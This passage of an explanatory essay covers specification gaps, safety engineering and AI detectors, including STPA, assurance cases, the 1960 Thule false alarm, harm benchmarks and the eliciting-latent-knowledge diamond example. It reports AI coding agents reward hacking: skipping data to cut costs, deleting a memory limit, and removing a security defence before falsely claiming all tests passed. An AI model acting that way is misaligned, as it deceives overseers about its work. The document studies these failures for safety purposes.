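After cases like these, it is tempting to conclude that any difference between a specification and people's intent will end badly if the search is powerful enough. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues for something close to this. He is writing about methods that train AI systems towards a formal representation of human values, such as a list of principles or a reward learned from people's preferences. He gives three reasons why no such representation can be complete:

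- What people choose does not establish what they ought to choose. Somebody who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a moral conviction, or may have misread the question.
- Values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, so no single score can rank every outcome.
- An AI system changes the world it works in, and the meaning of a value can change with it. Designers might train a system to be "transparent" by rewarding clear explanations. If it learns to give clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers, clarity and honesty come apart, and the training does not settle which of them people wanted.

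Spizzirri says that researchers have partial answers to each problem, but that each answer depends on the other problems already being solved. He concludes that these methods cannot by themselves keep a system aligned with human values as it becomes more capable and meets new situations, though he accepts that they have great practical value within that limit.

Sienicki and Sienicki say a mismatch between a specification and the intended requirements matters if optimising against the specification can select behaviour that violates those requirements. A mismatch alone is not enough. If a specification scores every design at twice its true value plus ten, every score is wrong, but the designs stay in the same order and a search picks the same winner. Leaving vibration out of a bridge specification matters because removing steel makes the bridge less stiff. Leaving out the paint colour also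 makes the specification incomplete, but removing steel does not change the colour.

They also prove that small errors can do only limited damage. Let v be the true value of a design and s its score, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε for any design the search could choose. Call the truly best design B and the highest-scoring design H. Then:

1. v(B) is at most s(B) + ε, because no error exceeds ε.
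2. s(B) is at most s(H), because H has the highest score.
3. s(H) is at most v(H) + ε, again because no error exceeds ε.

Together, these imply that v(B) is at most v(H) + 2ε. If no score is wrong by more than half a point, people can lose at most one point from the search, however long it runs.

The error must be small for "any design the search could choose", which is hard to ensure. A small average error guarantees nothing if the error is very large for a few designs. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the error may be small for tested designs and much larger for the ones that optimisation reaches. The balance factor may have been a fair guide to ordinary ways of placing experts, but it was useless for a program that ignored nearly all the experts. In the loophole example, ε would have to be 20, which is too large for the guarantee to mean much.

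The same shortcut can be harmless in one setting and a serious fault in another. On a record of requests from Meta's servers, Jitskit stored each value in a slot computed directly from the key. This was fast, and it worked because the keys were whole numbers with few gaps. With most other kinds of key, different values would have ended up in the same slot and the store would have returned wrong answers. Jitskit's auditor scrambled the keys to expose the problem, and the corrected store was 17% slower. But Liu and colleagues say that if users will supply only such numbers, the specification should include that fact, which would make the shortcut a legitimate optimisation.

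A mismatch between a specification and its intended goal is not necessarily dangerous. Spizzirri's three reasons support the claim that some mismatch will always remain, but they do not show that a search will select something unacceptable because of it. For instance, a system may avoid outcomes that nearly everyone would reject even if nobody can rank liberty against equality. He does describe one way that harm could follow, in which a language model trained against a fixed reward learns to give answers that score well without being good. How often this happens and how much it matters depend on the reward and the search.

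To apply Sienicki and Sienicki's test, somebody has to know which behaviours are acceptable and which ones the search could reach, and nobody can list either completely for a system in an open world. Their mathematics also assumes a fixed environment, while Spizzirri's third reason concerns systems that change their environment. The test can show that a mismatch is dangerous when somebody finds a bad design with a winning score, but it can rarely show that a mismatch is safe.

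Engineers can limit which designs a search can reach. Cheng and colleagues found that reward hacking was more frequent and harder to spot when AI models could rewrite a whole file instead of only a marked part of it. In one project, the search was supposed to improve only the function that chose a route for sending data between cloud services. Because the models could rewrite everything, they produced one program that cut the cost by 90% by not sending some of the data. Another program deleted the variable that held a memory limit, then caught the resulting error and carried on. Neither trick would have been possible if the models could have edited only the intended function. The restriction also rules out good designs that need larger changes, so Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

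## What do engineers do about a gap they cannot close?

Nobody can certify that a requirement captures everything people want, or that an environment model leaves nothing out. Engineers still build lifts and aircraft, so they look for omissions while these are easy to fix and try to limit the harm from the ones they miss.

### Asking people before building

Designers build prototypes to give people something to react to. A family might never think to tell a locksmith about the grandmother's stiff fingers, but she would complain within a minute of trying a sample keypad. However, a trial only uncovers problems that come up during it, and the family won't test whether they can work the lock during a fire.

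A designer can describe a boundary case that a trial won't produce and ask what should happen. For example, "Delete this file" leaves open whether the file should come back when somebody restores an old backup that contains it. Krentsel and colleagues, who give this example, want AI coding agents to look for cases in which two reasonable readings of R lead to different behaviour. If a new kind of case turns up in use, the agent should ask somebody. If nobody is available, it should take only actions that people can undo.

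A designer can also turn the answers into conditions that a computer can check. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) is named for the automatic translation of informal intent into checkable specifications. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, it might return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it might drop both 2s and return 1, 3, 4. The simplest checkable specification is a test, such as "this list must give 1, 3, 4". A contract states a rule for every list, such as "each number in the result occurs exactly once in the input", and the computer checks it whenever the program runs. A full logical specification lets a proof checker verify the program for all inputs before it runs. The stronger forms take more work, and Lahiri considers a few tests, written where misreading is most likely, an easy place to start.

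TiCoder chooses such tests by having a language model write several candidate programs and finding inputs on which they disagree. It then asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. TiCoder also can't catch a misreading that all the candidates share, because their outputs will agree and it won't ask the user a question.

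Lahiri says the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right. Expert reviewers can miss errors. They labelled as "strong" an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, without repeats, but an empty result satisfies that whatever the lists contain. An automated check found the omission. Such checks replace correct outputs with wrong ones to see whether the specification rejects them, so somebody still has to supply the correct outputs.

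### Checking the tests against the description

An AI coding agent usually receives a written task description and tests, and sometimes no program can satisfy both. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that agents rarely flag such a conflict and tend to cheat instead. Given one altered test, an agent removed a security defence that the description told it to preserve, then reported that all tests passed.

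SpecGuard looks for these conflicts before a coding agent starts work. It uses three AI agents of its own:

1. One reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs.
2. Another translates the tests into Lean.
3. The last writes a connector, which matches the situation in each test to an input of the specification.

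Lean then runs the specification on the tests. If the specification fails a test, any program that meets the specification must fail that test too, and Lean produces a proof of the conflict.

Biyani and Dvijotham took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and altered the tests so that they contradicted the descriptions. They compared SpecGuard with a simpler method that asks an AI model five times whether there is a conflict and takes the majority answer. Both methods used GPT-5.6 Sol.

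| Verdict | SpecGuard | Majority of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tests: conflict (correct) | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Altered tests: inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Altered tests: no conflict (wrong) | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Original tests: conflict (wrong) | 6.0% | 2.3% |

With this model, SpecGuard found no more conflicts than the simpler method, but it usually returned "inconclusive" where the simpler method wrongly cleared the task. It also proved the conflict in 51.1% of the altered tasks, the highest rate for any of the four models. The highest detection rate, with or without a proof, was 72.8%, using Claude Fable 5. A user of GPT-5.6 Sol who treated every inconclusive verdict as a warning would catch about 92% of the conflicts but also hold up about 24% of the unaltered tasks.

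Biyani and Dvijotham audited 99 wrong verdicts. In 69% of them the error was in the connector, where the specification and tests had to be matched. Another 20% came from the specification and 8% from the translation of the tests. None came from Lean's proof checking, so the errors were outside the proof, as with CompCert and the verified distributed systems. They also examined 60 cases in which SpecGuard had proved a conflict, and judged the translation into Lean faithful in 52.

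The altered tests were artificial, so SpecGuard was also tried on 22 real conflicts from recent software projects. It found nine, missed one and was inconclusive on twelve.

SpecGuard treats the description as correct and can't find anything missing from both the description and the tests. It would probably have passed the data store that recalculated its values instead of keeping them, because neither the requirement nor the tests covered keeping them.

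### Spare strength, alarms and guards

The oldest remedy for the model gap is a *safety factor*, the ratio of the load a structure can carry to the load its designers expect. The town's footbridge can withstand a stress of 355 MPa and should experience 185 MPa, so its safety factor is about 1.9. The spare strength allows for weak steel, a poor weld or an unusually heavy crowd, without anyone having to predict which will occur.

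But the error may be larger than the margin. The wall that broke on Sleipner A was calculated to be 1.7 times as strong as it needed to be, but its real strength was only a little over half the calculated figure. A safety factor also protects only against the kind of failure it covers. Tacoma Narrows was designed for a steady wind of 120 mph. Because the steady push of the wind grows with the square of its speed, the bridge had a margin of about eight against that push at 42 mph, yet it fell in a wind of that speed. Similarly, the footbridge's spare strength does not stop it from shaking.

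Engineers can also check whether their assumptions still hold while the system is running. Jackson's lift depends on the car coasting 8 inches after the motor stops. A sensor could measure this distance on every trip and call a mechanic when it reaches 9 inches, when the car would be stopping only three-quarters of an inch too high. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a monitor for each important assumption and a response decided in advance, such as returning to an older version. Because a monitor can't check an assumption that nobody wrote down, they also recommend taking measurements from independent sources. To test the alarms and back-ups, engineers use *fault injection*. They deliberately cause a fault, such as cutting off a sensor's signal, and see what happens, but this tests only the faults they think of.

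*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends *guards*, simple separate devices that keep a system within safe limits. In a nuclear power station, a guard can monitor a few temperatures, pressures and flows without a detailed model of the reactor core. But a guard has its own environment model. The lock on the A320's thrust reversers was a guard against opening them in the air. At Warsaw it kept them closed while the aircraft ran along the runway.

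### Hazard analysis that starts from losses

Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification. They attribute all such accidents to failures in *requirements validation*, which means checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. The claim is sweeping, and their only example is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

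Leveson argues in *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* that engineers should shift their attention from preventing component failures to enforcing constraints on the behaviour of the whole system. Components can cause an accident together even when each works as designed. Thomas (2018) gives the example of battery fires on the Boeing 787. One computer detected smoke in the battery bay and activated fans and valves to clear it. Another system detected that the battery was draining quickly and began shutting down electronics. Each response makes sense alone, but if the shutdown includes the fans, the smoke stays on board.

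Leveson's method is called STPA, for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps:

1. List the losses that people want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

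For the third step, analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and write a requirement to prevent each. The command to unlock an aircraft's thrust reversers might produce this table:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The computer does not give it | The reversers stay locked on the runway | Unlock them on the runway |
| The computer gives it at the wrong time | The reversers unlock in the air | Keep them locked in the air |
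| It comes too early, too late or out of order | They unlock nine seconds after first contact | Unlock them within one second of contact |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | They lock again when the aircraft bounces | Keep them unlocked until the aircraft has slowed |

In the fourth step, the analysts would ask how the computer could be nine seconds late. They would usually suspect its *process model*, the computer's internal record of the state of whatever it controls. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* notes that accidents often occur when this record is wrong. A later version of Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024) describes a computer that disables a spacecraft's thruster in flight because its process model wrongly shows that the craft has landed. At Warsaw, the process model wrongly showed that the aircraft was still in the air. A pilot taking part in the analysis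 could have pointed out that aircraft often land on one leg in a crosswind.

Starting from losses also helps with the requirement gap. The first list would probably include "the aircraft runs off the runway", which is missing from the textbook requirement about thrust reversers.

STPA can't supply knowledge that nobody on the team has. In 1938, a team studying the Tacoma Narrows design would surely have listed collapse in a high wind as a loss, but it would not have found flutter unless somebody remembered the bridges of the previous century. Bloomfield and Rushby say that writing good safety requirements is extremely difficult, and that hazard analysis is harder still.

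### Putting the doubts on record

Margins, monitors and hazard analyses produce a pile of documents, and somebody has to decide whether together they justify using the system. An *assurance case* sets out the reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped to develop the method, build theirs from four elements, which might look like this for the lift:

- **Claim:** the car stops level with the floor.
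- **Argument:** the motor stops when the sensor comes on, 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches.
- **Evidence:** tests of the controller and measurements of the coasting distance.
- **Defeater:** the brake may have worn since those measurements.

A *defeater* is a recorded doubt. Before anyone uses the lift, its engineers must either refute the doubt, perhaps with yearly measurements, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby keep defeaters in the finished case so later reviewers can see which doubts the engineers considered.

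Engineers also ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. The Warsaw aircraft's thousands of earlier flights are weak evidence that its brakes always start in time, because most of those flights would have looked the same if the brakes started late only when the aircraft landed fast, on one leg, on a wet runway.

Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a case that a system is safe only if nobody can think of new information that would change the conclusion. This is a high standard, but it depends on what people can think of, so the engineers who approved Tacoma Narrows might have met it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers, and recommend that somebody also write a case that the system is unsafe.

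In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby found that the safety frameworks of AI companies and governments relied on weak evidence such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The frameworks they examined did not mention guards or back-up components. They also explain that the traditional process is hard to apply to AI because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works, so engineers cannot check it against a specification as they would ordinary software. A general-purpose model also has no single environment in which to look for hazards, which leaves much of that work to whoever builds an application with it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through some representative applications in full.

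Bloomfield and Rushby say that the "guaranteed safe AI" proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues covers only three of the eight steps in traditional safety engineering. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, requirements validation or the assurance case, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider the most failure-prone steps.

Testing alone could not replace this work for the most dangerous systems, because engineers may need to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

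### One failure from start to finish

An assurance case can become wrong when the world changes or somebody learns something new. Krentsel and colleagues therefore distinguish two loops. In the *inner loop*, a developer or AI agent revises a program until the evaluator accepts it. In the *outer loop*, people use evidence from tests and real use to revise the requirement, the environment model or the evaluator itself. For the data store that recalculated the benchmark's values, the outer loop would run as follows:

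1. *Keep the evidence.* The reviewer has noticed a sixfold speedup. The team saves the program, the benchmark and the settings, so that anyone can reproduce the result.
2. *Find out what was wrong.* The team finds both a requirement gap, because nothing said that the store must keep its users' data, and a model gap, because the test values were predictable.
3. *Revise.* The team adds the missing requirement and makes the test values unpredictable. It may also add a monitor that compares each value the store returns with the value the user wrote.
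4. *Run the inner loop again.* The old program now fails, and the agent has to find another.
5. *Release the new program gradually.* It first handles recorded requests, then copies of live requests whose results do not reach users, then a small group of users, and finally everyone. The team decides beforehand what would make it stop, and tests its way of going back.

If the team had only told the agent to remove the trick, the requirement would still have allowed another. But the revised requirement covers only the omission that somebody noticed. It doesn't require the store to reclaim space taken up by old data, so if a small group used the store for long enough, the disk could fill up and the outer loop would start again.

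The outer loop needs people with the authority to say what the system should do, and Krentsel and colleagues expect these people's attention to become the scarcest resource. They also warn that automating the routine cases can leave people with only the rare, difficult ones and too little practice to handle them. Old repairs can also become faults. If engineers double a time limit because another service is slow, somebody has to remember to restore the old limit when that service improves.

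### Failures that people cannot see or survive

If the data store's trick had made it only 10% faster, the reviewer might not have looked at the code. The London Millennium Bridge's swaying on opening day was much easier to notice, and the bridge survived, so its engineers could fix it.

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that for advanced AI people may not get such a warning. He agrees that trying designs and fixing what goes wrong works in most technical fields. But it depends on seeing the problem, and he describes several ways that can fail:

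- An executive pays software developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently.
- Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly. The harm took decades of use on a large scale to appear, so no laboratory test would have revealed it.
- Somebody asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage. It works, and the plans spread, but nobody has asked whether the design could easily become a bomb.

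Wentworth is especially critical of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate an AI system's behaviour and training favours what they rate highly. He thinks it works like the executive's bonus. Training removes the problems raters notice and selects for behaviour whose problems they miss, as when the simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object.

In the discussion below Wentworth's post, one commenter objected that such training can fix some problems while hiding others, so what matters is whether it fixes enough. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible problems anyway, because customers complain. He thought it very unlikely that a little more of the same work would make the difference, and put the chance that relying on iteration fails to align advanced AI "close to 1". He agreed with another commenter that the underlying problem was an irreversible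 catastrophe rather than a sudden leap in AI's abilities, because iteration may eventually find a solution but would have to find it before the catastrophe.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) accepts that iteration would probably fail but disputes that anyone can know this. It considers an AI system trained to accept human correction and estimates its chances of avoiding three dangers: 75% for a sudden jump in ability, 50% for deception and 30% for confusion about what people want. Multiplying these gives about 11%, assuming the dangers are independent, and the post describes the numbers as thinking out loud. It also compares the problem to teaching algebra, where a teacher can't see inside a student's mind but can still get evidence of understanding from harder and more varied exams.

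Wentworth answered that when people measure something easy instead of something hard, they are usually wrong about how the two are related and would do better to ignore the easy measurement. He acknowledged that some fields avoid this mistake, for example when enough customers can recognise a problem.

Neither side can test its estimate, and most of Wentworth's examples are imaginary. His advice to ignore indirect measurements also seems too strong. Arup could not observe walkers' thoughts directly, but it used crowd tests to work out how much damping to add, though it already knew that the bridge swayed. Whatever the odds, Wentworth is right about the more modest point that people can learn from a failure in use only if they can see it and can still act on it.

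### Practices that do not wait for a failure

When a failure is hard to see, the outer loop may never start. Safety factors and guards still work because they don't depend on anybody noticing the problem. So do hazard analysis and SpecGuard's comparison, because both happen before the system is in use. A monitor helps if its measurements come from a source the hidden problem can't affect. For example, the executive could count customers' complaints instead of error messages.

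When people can see a failure but could not recover from it, they can still learn from simulations and small trials if small failures resemble large ones. They don't always, since some footbridges barely move until the crowd reaches a critical number. The best remedy is to remove the hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. This argument doesn't depend on a record of past accidents, and they consider it much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely.

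Most of these practices work against a hidden, irreversible failure only if somebody imagined it in advance. Limits on what a system can reach are a partial exception. A program with no network connection and no passwords can't break into another organisation's computers, whatever mistake it makes, so engineers don't have to predict the mistake. They do have to make sure the limits are real, which they were not in the tests Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Isolation also doesn't prevent harm from the system's answers. It would not have helped with the fusion generator, because people asked for the plans and built the generator themselves.

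## What does the specification of a detector leave out?

On 5 October 1960, an American radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a missile attack after its radar picked up the moon. The station had been operating for less than a week. It was the first part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which the Air Force was building to get at least 15 minutes' notice of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The station's signals set off the highest alarm level then in use at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado.

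The station was a *detector*, a system that sorts cases into acceptable and undesirable, or raises an alarm at undesirable ones. Smoke alarms, cancer screening and programs that check an AI model's answers for harmful content are detectors too. An engineer can measure with a ruler whether a lift has stopped level with the floor. But a detector's requirement contains a word like "attack" or "harmful", which somebody has to replace with something a machine can calculate.

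### Moonrise

According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force history, the Thule radars sent out two flat beams, one tilted 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. The rising moon entered the lower beam, and about 20 minutes later the upper one. A missile's whole flight from the Soviet Union would have taken only 33 to 46 minutes. The computers were supposed to predict where each missile would land, but no predictions appeared, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) reports that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, did the same.

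Other accounts are more dramatic. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, writes that the system indicated an attack with 99.9% certainty, but neither history mentions that figure. Smith describes an emergency conference at which participants took into account that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. McManus, who worked at Thule as a radar technician, recalls in his memoir *BMEWS* (1996) that the doors of NORAD's bunker in Cheyenne Mountain stayed locked for several hours. He must be wrong about the bunker, because in 1960 NORAD was still running its operations from a building at an air base.

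According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the radars had "worked up to every specification". In Ray's summary, the Air Force's November 1957 requirement called for a system that worked in all weather and rejected false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but it did not mention the moon.

A radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return. From 2,500 nautical miles, the range of the Thule radars, an echo takes about 0.03 seconds. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, so the echo looked like a recent pulse returning from something much closer. Engineers solved the problem with what McManus calls a "Moon Gater". When the moon was due to rise, the device shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half so that they rejected the late echoes.

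Vehicles driving near the radar reflectors later caused more false alarms, and so did equipment that technicians used for maintenance. Then satellites and their fragments began setting off alarms, even though the launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, had prompted the Air Force to write the requirement. Engineers modified the system in July 1961 to stop these alarms.

As with the car's handbrake, the kind of gap the moonrise exposed depends on what the Air Force had required. It was a model gap if the system had to reject every false alarm, and a requirement gap if the system had to reject only what was on the list.

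### From harm to alarm

A detector's goal changes several times between the harm that people want to prevent and what they do about an alarm. Each version is easier to work with than the one before but can leave out part of it.

| Step | At Thule | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to be prevented | Nuclear war | – |
| Concept of an undesirable case | A Soviet missile attack | A war that begins with a false alarm |
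| Operational definition | Objects that cross the beams on a path towards North America | Missiles from submarines, or on paths outside the beams |
| Labelled sample | Simulated attacks | Anything nobody thought to simulate |
| Score | An expected 99% chance of detecting an attack | How often the alarm is false |
| Alarm | Level five at NORAD | Reasons to doubt it |
| What people do | Look for predicted impacts, and wait | – |

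The *operational definition* is the labelling rule or measurement that stands in for "undesirable" when people train and test a detector. Different definitions of the same word can give opposite results. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) compares automated ways of judging whether an AI model's answer is harmful, many of which give written criteria to another AI model. Under some criteria, an answer counts as harmful if it is unsafe. More recent criteria also require it to be relevant to the request and useful. Suppose somebody asks how to make a poison and the model replies with a racist joke. The
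answer is harmful under the first kind of criteria but not the second, because it does not help anyone make poison. Which definition is better depends on whether the people responsible are worried about offensive language or about people making poison.

The labelled sample matters even more when a detector learns from examples, because the sample takes the place of a written specification. People often combine samples made under different rules. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of AI models as content moderators, draws on seven earlier benchmarks that cover, among other things, moral violations and veiled hostility towards social groups. It keeps each benchmark's own rule for what counts as unsafe, because the rules differ. Averaging the seven results would give a score for "unsafe content" that doesn't correspond to any one definition.

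A warning system can also raise a false alarm when its sensors are working correctly. On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed missiles on their way from Soviet submarines, although the warning sensors had detected nothing. NORAD's computers tested their communication lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles. As Borning explains, a chip failed, and the system began putting random digits in place of the zeros. About 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines before officers cancelled the alert a little over three minutes later.

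If Soviet observers had seen those preparations, they might have put their own forces on alert, and the Americans might have responded in turn. A missile-attack detector could in this way help cause a nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that a malfunction might someday produce another false alert. He wanted to keep relying on the people in the system to catch it.

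### A hundred false alarms for each true one

Two numbers usually describe a detector's accuracy. *Sensitivity*, also called *recall*, is the share of undesirable cases that it flags. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable cases that it lets through. Even if both are 99%, how far to trust an alarm also depends on *prevalence*, the share of undesirable cases among all the cases the detector checks in use.

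If the prevalence is 1 in 10,000, then a million cases will include 100 undesirable ones.

| | Undesirable cases | Acceptable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The detector raises 101 false alarms for each true one, so an alarm is right slightly less than 1% of the time. In general, the number of false alarms for each true alarm is

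(1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence)

If half the cases are undesirable, the same detector raises only one false alarm for every 99 true ones. Many tests use samples like this. Safety-Flag, for example, takes about 200 items from each of its benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. This is a sensible way to check whether a model tends to flag too much or too little, but the share of alarms that are correct on such a test is very weak evidence of the share that will be correct in use.

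The detector would need a specificity of about 99.99% for half of its alarms to be true at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. Testing it on a hundred acceptable items cannot show whether it has reached that level, because even with a specificity of 99% it would have a 37% chance of raising no false alarms.

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth having. This one raises the chance that a case is undesirable from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. If a second detector, just as accurate, checks every case the first one flagged, about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones will remain. But this works only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. The mistakes at Thule were not independent, since both beams reported the moon. NORAD's later procedures called for confirmation from a different kind of system, such as radar to confirm what satellites had detected.

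People can also use what they know about prevalence. In Smith's account of the moonrise, the officers considered Khrushchev's visit and the fairly low level of international tension. Both made a surprise attack less likely before anyone looked at a radar screen. Borning warns that in a crisis, officers would be less ready to dismiss a warning. The same false alarm would then be more dangerous, even though the radar's accuracy would be unchanged.

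Too many false alarms can also change how people respond to true ones. In 1958 the Air Force sent 73 test flights through the DEW Line, a chain of radars across the Arctic that watched for bombers. Wainstein and colleagues report that the main search radars detected every flight. Their alarms also went off about 9,750 times, and only 14% of these seemed genuine. Clouds, ice and electronic interference probably caused many of the others. A second type of radar sometimes gave four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it. If they had begun to ignore its alarms, its sensitivity would not have helped.

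### Same recall, different misses

Even an accurate count of misses can hide how serious they are. Suppose two content filters screen the same 1,000 harmful messages, of which 950 are insults and 50 are severe, such as instructions for making a poison. If each filter catches 950 messages, they have the same number of misses, even if one misses 50 insults and the other misses all 50 severe messages.

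| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe messages caught | 48 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Insults caught | 902 of 950 | 950 of 950 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |

Filter A misses about the same share of insults as of recipes for poison. Filter B has learned to recognise abusive language, so it catches every insult but misses every recipe, because the recipes are politely worded. If a recipe does a hundred times as much harm as an insult, Filter A prevents about 96% of the harm and Filter B prevents 16%.

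A specification that labels each message either harmful or acceptable leaves out how severe the harm is. A score could account for severity by giving severe messages more weight, but somebody would have to decide how much worse a poison recipe is than an insult. Reporting recall separately for severe messages avoids that decision, though people still need to agree on which messages are severe.

Some scores can even reward a detector that makes no distinctions at all. The *F1 score* combines recall with *precision*, the share of alarms that are true:

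F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose half the cases in a test are unsafe. A rule that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 score is 0.67. A detector with a precision of 80% and a recall of 55% scores only 0.65, even though it can tell some cases apart, because F1 doesn't count the acceptable cases that a detector correctly lets through.

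*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a similar result on R-Judge, a benchmark in which AI models judge whether an AI agent's recorded behaviour is unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" scored higher than five of the model versions. The paper recommends publishing the full counts of correct and incorrect answers, like those in the table for the million cases, and not relying on F1 alone when acceptable cases matter.

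### Does the score measure what its name suggests?

A benchmark's name implies what it measures. If a company reports that its model scored 90 on a "safety" benchmark, readers will assume that the number describes how safe the model is. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed ways of assessing it for concepts such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

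A measure can be consistent without being valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of the concept it is meant to measure. Without the Moon Gater, the Thule radars might have been consistently wrong, reporting an attack at every moonrise in their sector.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well language-model benchmarks support the claims people make from them. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and chose 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about the papers. Among the results:

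- 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested. Benchmarks for AI alignment often had this problem, with concepts such as "harmlessness".
- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

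The percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. On 46 papers reviewed twice, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A benchmark can still be useful when its definition is contested. Bean and colleagues recommend that its designers say which definition they chose and what it excludes, so readers know what the score covers.

One way to check the validity of benchmarks is to compare how they rank models. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should put models in roughly the same order, and should agree more than two that measure different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tried this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concerned safety. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently.

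The benchmarks may still be good, since two benchmarks for "bias" might each measure a different kind of bias well. But a buyer who chose a model because it came first on one could not assume that it would do well on the other.

Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ-accuracy, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, may be mislabeled. Its rankings matched those of reasoning benchmarks more closely than those of other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore improve its bias score by making its model better at reasoning. Recent announcements of commercial models often report no other bias benchmark.

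*Safety, or Just Capability?* found a more encouraging result for AgentHarm, which measures how harmful AI agents are. Models that did well on it also tended to resist attempts to talk them out of their safety rules, even after allowing for differences in general knowledge. The correlation was 0.72, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.17 to 0.97. The two measures also overlap in what they test, so some agreement was likely.

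*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) questions whether a model has a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. If it doesn't, a benchmark can't measure that tendency. One model might refuse every question about explosives but readily help with fraud, while another does the opposite. Both could score 50%, and the score would not help predict whether either model would refuse the next request.

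### What the labeller would have believed

At Thule, according to McManus, the angles and speeds of the moon's echoes did not fit those of a real threat. The computers had evidence against an attack while they were warning of one. Engineers could correct this once they knew the echoes came from the moon. The problem is harder to correct when a detector learns from examples and the people who label them can't tell what is really happening.

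*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera's view so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches for actions that lead to videos predicted to look good to people.

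Many of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One plan might let a thief take the diamond after putting a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor would somehow have to take the photograph into account. Christiano and colleagues use the term *latent knowledge* for information like this, which is inside a model but missing from its output.

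One option is to add a *reporter*, a part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would have to train it on easy cases, where they can see what happened, because they would mislabel the hard ones. The reporter might learn either of two methods from this training. A *truthful* reporter says what the predictor's calculations represent as happening. An *imitating* reporter works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer.

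| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Labeller's answer | Truthful reporter | Imitating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a photograph | No | Yes | No | Yes |

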